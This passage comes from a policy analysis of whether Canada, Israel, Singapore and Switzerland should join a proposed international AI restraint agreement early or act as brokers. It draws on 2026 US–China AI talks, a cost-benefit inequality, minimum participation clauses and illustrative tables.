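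Switzerland also faces competition as a broker, some of it in the same city. In July 2026 Geneva hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, a UN process open to every member state. Rösti called there for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Finnish and Norwegian leaders have their own talks on the Call for Control, and China has a new AI organisation. AI diplomacy now has many more than two brokers, and in the small network above, adding just a second one halved the first one's share of the traffic.

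### When the great powers talk directly

During the trade war of 2025, American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. They needed to meet outside both countries, but evidently any of several places would do. In 2026 the two countries held their main discussions of AI on each other's territory.

| 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing | After a state visit by President Trump, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance |
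| 20 September | New York | Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI alongside trade |
| 25 September | Washington | Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit with plans for an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | The two presidents discussed AI safety and human control of military AI |

South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports the May announcement, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports the New York talks. Neither mentions a third country as host or go-between. A third country may have helped in private, and the 2024 Geneva meeting may have made later contact easier, but the two governments did not need a broker to begin talking.

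*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September announcements from Washington and Beijing. Both include an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a direct channel for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised another exchange by November, while China's State Council called it AI and said the exchange would take place in November.

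On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

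The Shenzhen meeting produced an important but vague understanding. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that used AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is less well documented.

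The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". It is unclear whether the new dialogue held its own session in November or the presidents' conversation took its place.

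This record supports the idea that brokers matter less once the great powers talk. Within two months, direct talks produced an understanding between the two presidents and plans for an incident channel, more official commitment than the Singapore Consensus obtained. But neither limits the training of frontier models. Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead, and three days before the summit the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

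A broker could therefore still be useful. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and outside experts could help draft a definition. If the two powers started sharing test results, each might want an independent laboratory to repeat the other's tests. Other countries also have an interest in hearing about an incident, but neither government has publicly offered to pass on alerts. A state with good access to both could press them to do so.

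Direct talks between Xi and Trump could also break down. China threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and the trade truce has a January deadline. If the presidents stopped meeting, a third-country venue would become useful again. A small state can prepare for that by keeping its contacts and technical staff in place, though it cannot control when they will be needed.

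### Canada and Israel

Canada is poorly placed to mediate between Washington and Beijing. In December 2018 it arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at the United States' request. China then detained two Canadians for nearly three years. Relations have improved since, but Beijing has good reason to see Canada as an American ally in any serious dispute over technology.

Canada's researchers have better access than its government does. Yoshua Bengio helped plan the Singapore meeting and has worked with senior Chinese scientists in international dialogues on AI safety. The government is more likely to be useful between the United States and other middle powers. As a G7 member that signed both calls, Canada could explain to Washington what those countries would accept. The landmine ban suggests that Canada is better at building coalitions than at carrying messages between rivals.

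Israel has the weakest case as a broker between the two powers. It is plainly aligned with Washington, and China has little reason to send messages through Israel that it could give the Americans directly. By Kydd's reasoning, a close ally can sometimes persuade its patron to make concessions, but Israel has shown no interest in doing so on AI. Israel could be more useful within the American camp, where it has technical ties to the United Arab Emirates, another signatory of the San Francisco Declaration. Those ties might help protect supply chains, but they would not bring China closer to a restraint agreement.

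## Joining early or brokering: the choice for each country

If a restraint agreement opened for signature, Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland would each have to decide how soon to sign it. A government that joins while others hesitate can help bring the agreement about and shape its terms. A government that waits can try to mediate, and can usually still sign later. The better choice depends on who leads the agreement, because that largely determines what members receive and which powers they offend by signing.

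### The decision as an inequality

Joining early is better than waiting or brokering if

Δp·V + S + A > C + L + B.

The gains are on the left:

- Δp is how much the state's early signature raises the chance that the agreement forms, and V is what a working agreement is worth to that state.
- S is a founder's influence over the rules and appointments.
- A is promised access to chips, models and shared findings, including access that outsiders would lose.

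The costs are on the right:

- C is the capability the state forgoes, such as models it may no longer train and research it has to stop.
- L is the harm it suffers from its patron's displeasure.
- B is the influence and goodwill it would have earned as a broker.

V affects the decision only when multiplied by Δp, because a country enjoys a safer world whether or not it signed. A government could believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still wait, if it thought its signature would change nothing. The same logic applies to what a country gives up by signing. If Singapore would sign in 2029 anyway, signing in 2027 means forgoing capability for only two extra years.

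A patron can retaliate the day after a country signs, but limits on training start only when the agreement enters into force. An early signatory could therefore suffer L for an agreement that never takes effect.

A government should discount A for the chance that its supplier breaks the promise. American allies lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and Singapore faced a milder restriction in November. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. A day later, the United States announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but Singapore's signature did not earn it an exemption. The rule targets Chinese firms that use chips in other countries' data centres, and Washington may grant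 most of the licences.

### How a minimum participation clause helps

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied why countries join treaties that nobody can force them to keep. He looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, a treaty could keep many members only when cooperation achieved little more than countries would have achieved separately. When it could achieve much more, most countries did better by leaving the work to a few others.

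Barrett's later book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) examines how negotiators can change these incentives. They can include a minimum participation clause, under which obligations start only when a set number of states has joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from parties accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also restricted trade with non-members, and an AI agreement could similarly restrict chip sales to them.

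Such a clause protects early members from restraining themselves alone. It can also raise Δp. Suppose there are 20 candidates, the threshold is 15, and each of the other 19 states joins independently with probability 0.7. One state's signature is decisive if exactly 14 of the others join. The chance of that is

11,628 × 0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.19,

where 11,628 is the number of ways to choose 14 states from 19. The state therefore decides the outcome about 19% of the time. Other thresholds give it much less influence:

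| Members needed | Chance of agreement without this state | Chance with it | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 99% | 2% |
| 15 | 28% | 47% | 19% |
| 18 | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If an agreement needs few ratifications to enter into force, other states will probably supply them on their own, and if it needs very many, some other state will probably refuse. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States, China and Israel, which have signed but not ratified it.

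The 19% figure depends heavily on the states deciding independently, which real governments rarely do. Suppose the political mood is equally likely to be good or bad, and each state joins with probability 0.9 in a good mood and 0.5 in a bad one. The average is still 0.7, but one state is decisive only about 2% of the time, because usually either nearly everyone joins or far too few do. A respected early member could raise Δp again by persuading others to join, as Canada did in the landmine negotiations.

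A decisive state can also ask for something in return. After the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, the treaty could not reach its emissions threshold without Russia. The EU backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization in May 2004, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. Russia had this leverage because the threshold was based on emissions, and Russia's were large. A country like Switzerland would seldom be decisive under such a threshold.

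### An agreement led by the United States and China

If the United States and China led the agreement, as in the MIRI draft, a small state's signature would barely change the probability that it formed, so Δp would be close to zero. Switzerland, for example, could not create the agreement by signing before the two powers had agreed, and once they had, it would exist whether or not Switzerland signed.

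Members would also face almost no displeasure from the patron, because the patron would want its partners to join. The choice is then mostly a matter of weighing A against C. Access would be very valuable, since both main suppliers of AI would favour members and refuse outsiders. This is a strong reason to join, though a self-interested one.

Founders would have modest influence in an agreement with two members on its council. But a small state could best reduce C during drafting, because negotiators would still be choosing the training limit and defining banned research. It should bargain over those terms and then sign on the first day.

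The leaders have not offered any such agreement. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He also said that the technology had some negative aspects and needed care. He and President Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump objected to global rules, so his position might leave room for a bilateral deal that other countries could join later.

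### The Vassal's Wager and the coalition against it

The other possible founders are middle powers, acting without the United States or China. The argument for this begins with how little such countries can do alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that they would struggle to compete in a race to superintelligence and could not individually pressure the great powers to stop. One remaining strategy is to ally with a great power and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the ally to come out well, four things have to go right:

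1. Its patron develops superintelligence before the rival does.
2. The patron keeps control of the system.
3. The race does not cause a devastating war, for instance because the power that is behind attacks the leader's laboratories.
4. The patron respects its ally's sovereignty afterwards, when the ally could no longer resist.

For example, if a government gave each of the four steps an 80% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, it would estimate the chance of a good outcome at 41%.

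The wager looks this bad partly because of the assumption that AI systems will do most AI research. The country with the best systems would then also improve them fastest, and its lead would grow until it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody else could resist it. The paper accepts that events become much harder to predict if progress levels off before then. In that case the wager would look more like an ordinary alliance, which a country can leave or renegotiate.

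Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, proposed that middle powers reject the wager and deter everyone, including the great powers, from building superintelligence. Members would accept verification like that in the MIRI draft and then press others to adopt it.

Members would increase the pressure on outsiders in steps, first restricting exports of AI hardware and software to them and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider went on with more dangerous research, members would move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation. They would announce the triggers in advance and act together, so that no single member took all the retaliation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

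The proposal assumes that pressure could eventually split the great powers. Either could badly damage the other's AI programme by joining the coalition, and the one that held out would face both its rival and much of the world economy. The coalition would have to form early, because a government that thought superintelligence was close might accept almost any economic loss to build it first.

The agreement has a minimum participation clause, under which it takes effect when signatories have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The GDP condition is fairly easy to meet, since the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 30% of world output. But they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so the coalition would also need India, or a combination such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration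 and was not on the launch list of the Call for Control.

Under this clause India could be decisive, but Singapore, with 0.07% of the world's population, almost never would be. Canada has about 2% of world GDP and 0.5% of the population, so it would influence whether the coalition formed mainly by persuading other governments.

The coalition also needs four things to go right. It has to reach the threshold, hold its members together under American or Chinese retaliation, make the great powers give way without a war, and then verify that they have stopped. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is again 41%. So the dangers of the wager do not by themselves show that the coalition is the better choice. A government would have to compare the steps one by one, and the chance of holding members together under retaliation looks lower than 80%.

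### Rival plans for middle powers

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China, so middle powers should demand continued access to frontier AI in return for their support. They can strengthen their position by hosting data centres, using American models widely and buying shares in the companies that make them. If Washington refuses, they can threaten to turn to China.

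Forethought also proposes a fallback for allies that lose their leverage anyway. It says they should first ask for a pause or slowdown. If the United States refuses, they should ask it to design any superintelligence not to help crush other countries. Forethought admits that this promise would be very hard to verify, and that making it truly binding would require permanently handing political and military power to AI.

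This plan suits countries that supply something the United States needs. Forethought has in mind Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, several of which make chips or chipmaking equipment. Canada, Singapore and Switzerland have much less to withhold. Israel has chip designers, but if it threatened to turn to China, the threat would not be credible. The same threat from Canada would not be much more credible, given its trade agreement with the United States.

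Chatham House gives similar advice, calling deliberate alignment with one great power the most coherent route for many middle powers. Like Forethought, it suggests that countries negotiate guaranteed access directly with AI companies. But a company's guarantee would not have helped in June, because the American government overrode the company.

European researchers have proposed that middle powers build frontier AI of their own. Uppsala University (2026) describes "AI bridge powers" that would pool computing power, energy, talent and data. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea form a club to research cheaper paths to frontier AI, share computing facilities and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems.

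The club's members would develop AI first and might discuss governance later, because most middle powers currently care more about innovation than regulation. If the club succeeded, its members would have something valuable to give up in a restraint agreement, which would raise C for each of them but also strengthen their claim to side payments. The immediate problem is scale, as ECFR counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from everyone else.

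According to Reed, Anton Leicht estimates that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Canada's investment in Cohere is well under 1% of that. Forethought thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up at all.

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* criticizes the deterrent coalition most directly. He says the proposal is honest about what stopping the great powers would take, but calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that greatly rewards any member who defects. Every member would know that Washington could offer cheap chips to whichever one left first. He also expects attempts to bind Washington from abroad to fail, and argues that they make safety policies less popular in the United States. He thinks middle powers should protect themselves against misuse and economic decline, and that doing so might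 one day make them strong enough to influence development.

Leicht's point about defection is strong. A minimum participation clause protects members before the agreement takes effect, but once American sanctions begin, each member has a reason to make a separate deal. The coalition's trade penalties would deter defectors only if they hurt more than those sanctions.

His claim that Washington will not yield is less secure. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* reports that when Trump threatened to take Greenland, European leaders stood by Denmark, and he settled for a security pact after markets fell and Europe prepared to retaliate. But those leaders were defending an ally's territory, which is a more popular cause than changing American policy on AI. The article also says that middle powers have shown more feebleness than defiance since Carney's Davos speech, and that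 Brazil, South Africa and India are unsure why Canada should lead them.

These disagreements depend on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, guaranteed access to one would be worthless and Forethought's bargain would fail. If control is likely, a halt would give up large benefits, and a government might reasonably prefer the bargain. None of the four governments has publicly taken a firm position on this.

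### Illustrative values

The values below are illustrative judgments, not measurements, on a scale where a working agreement between the great powers is worth 100. For the agreement led by the United States and China, V is 100 and Δp is 1%, so Δp·V is 1. For the deterrent coalition, V is 50 because the great powers would at first stay outside it, and Δp is a generous 10%, so Δp·V is 5.

| Country | Leader | Δp·V | S | A | C | L | B | Total for | Total against |
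|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | US and China | 1 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| Canada | Middle powers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 11 | 26 |
| Israel | US and China | 1 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Israel | Middle powers | 5 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 6 | 40 |
| Singapore | US and China | 1 | 2 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Singapore | Middle powers | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 27 |
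| Switzerland | US and China | 1 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Switzerland | Middle powers | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 22 |

With these values, every country except Israel should join the great powers' agreement early, and none should join the deterrent coalition early. The second result is more robust. Δp would have to exceed 34% for Switzerland to join the coalition and 40% for Canada, but even the favourable example with 20 candidates gave 19%.

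Much of the disagreement over the coalition is about the size of V. A government that was sure superintelligence would otherwise destroy it would reject these values, because its V would be far larger than every other term. With a V of 1,000, even a Δp of 3% would be enough for Canada.

### Canada

Canada should generally join early, because it has little role as a broker between Washington and Beijing to lose and is better at building coalitions. It should seek a training limit that would not restrict Cohere, then sign a great-power agreement at once. It should also help found middle-power agreements on testing, incident reporting and verification, but stay out of any coalition that threatens to sanction the United States.

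American displeasure explains the difference. Arab News reports in *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership* that Trump has already suggested Canada's plan to become an associate member of the EU could be a "hostile act" and has threatened tariffs on Europe over it. The plan includes nothing like an embargo on American AI. With the illustrative values, L would have to fall from 20 to below 5 before Canada should join the deterrent coalition.

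Canada's strategy is close to this verdict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how Canada has given up comprehensive AI legislation in favour of its own AI capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. According to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026), Carney wants to work through the G7, the G20 and such coalitions, and said on 2 December that the next six months would be essential for seeing whether the leading AI powers could agree on safety measures. Two days earlier, Canadian authorities had revealed a breach of government networks, including those of the defence and foreign ministries. AI tools had apparently made the breach easier. An attack like that probably makes Canada value an agreement more.

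An early member also needs something to contribute. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their own findings. If Canada gave its AI safety institute that power, other founders would have a working model to copy, and Canada's influence among them would grow.

Confidence in this verdict is moderate. If the United States retaliated specifically over a modest AI agreement, for example by imposing a tariff or cutting off access to models, the advice to found one would be reversed. No such retaliation is publicly known to have followed the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

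### Singapore

Singapore should broker for now and sign on the first day if both great powers support an agreement. Singapore depends on American chips and Chinese trade, so an agreement that includes both powers would protect most of what it values. Joining the deterrent coalition would put it at odds with both.

The November licence rule slightly weakens the first part of this advice. If loyalty does not guarantee chips, Singapore has more reason to want binding commitments on access. But it has little power to force the United States to make them, and one of the few things it can offer is its usefulness to both the United States and China. Continuing to work with researchers from both countries seems a better use of that position than signing a coalition text early.

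We have high confidence that Singapore should stay out of a deterrent coalition and moderate confidence that it should act as a broker. If China stopped sending serious participants to Singapore's meetings, the benefit of brokering would shrink to almost nothing. In that case, Singapore should use its alignment with Washington to bargain for guaranteed access, as Forethought recommends.

### Switzerland

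Switzerland has the strongest case for hosting first. Leading a bloc before the Geneva summit of June 2027 would weaken its role there, and it has a tradition of neutrality to protect. An early promise would also be worth less because Swiss domestic procedure is slow.

A great-power agreement would still be worth joining early for Switzerland. The margin in the table is thin, 13 against 10, mainly because Switzerland might have something to offer as a neutral inspector. It could keep that role as a member, as its laboratory work for the chemical weapons ban shows. If it could do the same for AI, its B would fall and the case for joining would be stronger. A ceiling on training high enough to allow another model like Apertus would also strengthen the case.

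The deterrent coalition would be much harder to reconcile with Swiss neutrality. Switzerland has adopted economic sanctions before, but it could hardly sign a text that treats foreign AI research as an armed attack.

Confidence that Switzerland should put hosting first is moderate to high until the summit and lower afterwards. If the United States or China sent only junior officials to Geneva, or stayed away, Switzerland would have little value as a broker left to protect. In that case, it should endorse the Call for Control and join practical work on testing.

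### Israel

Israel should neither join early nor try to broker. It would be of almost no use as a broker between the great powers, and joining a deterrent coalition would require it to threaten the United States, which arms it. The coalition's doctrine of self-defence might seem familiar to Israel, which bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the possible targets would now include the United States.

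A great-power agreement is a closer decision for Israel. It would gain access but have to stop some chip research, and inspectors might ask to see sites it considers vital to its security. The illustrative totals are 12 for joining and 15 against, so Israel should wait at first and negotiate for a security exemption. If an exemption cut C by more than 3 points, joining would become the better choice.

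Confidence is very high in the verdict on the middle-power coalition and low in the verdict on the great-power agreement. An American decision to make military aid or AI access conditional on Israel's signature is the development most likely to reverse the second verdict. Israel would then lose more by waiting than the research it was trying to protect. The United States did not set such a condition for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

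### Whether a state can do both

Governments have often combined joining with brokering. Canada organised the mine ban negotiations and was the first country to ratify the treaty. Finland, then neutral, hosted the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security and signed its final document. Qatar hosts a large American air base and also hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban. Singapore's "selective alignment", as Tran calls it, is a looser example.

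Membership conflicts with mediation mainly when the agreement is directed against one of the parties. A member of a US–China agreement could still mediate a dispute over an inspection, because both powers would have accepted the same rules. A member of the deterrent coalition could not credibly mediate between Washington and Beijing while threatening both with embargoes. The Call for Control falls between these two cases, and signing it has probably done little to reduce either government's trust in Singapore.

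A government that is unsure whether an agreement will succeed has reason to host first, because hosting is easier to undo than joining. A host can usually sign later. The Paris Call, for example, remains open to new endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. But a state that joins a bloc and then leaves will not regain its reputation for neutrality so quickly.

A country can wait too long, however. Forethought warns that middle powers will lose leverage as the United States pulls further ahead, and the coalition's designers make a similar point about automated AI research. A would-be broker should also join if an agreement it supports needs only one more signature, since Δp is then close to 100%.

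A conditional pledge could avoid some of this conflict. Switzerland could announce in Geneva that it would seek ratification of a restraint agreement once the United States and China had both signed. Singapore could promise the same and offer to host inspectors' training in the meantime. Neither would offend a patron by joining a camp against it, and each would give Washington and Beijing a little more reason to expect others to follow. Either pledge would be more convincing if its government prepared the necessary law and trained the inspectors before it had to sign.
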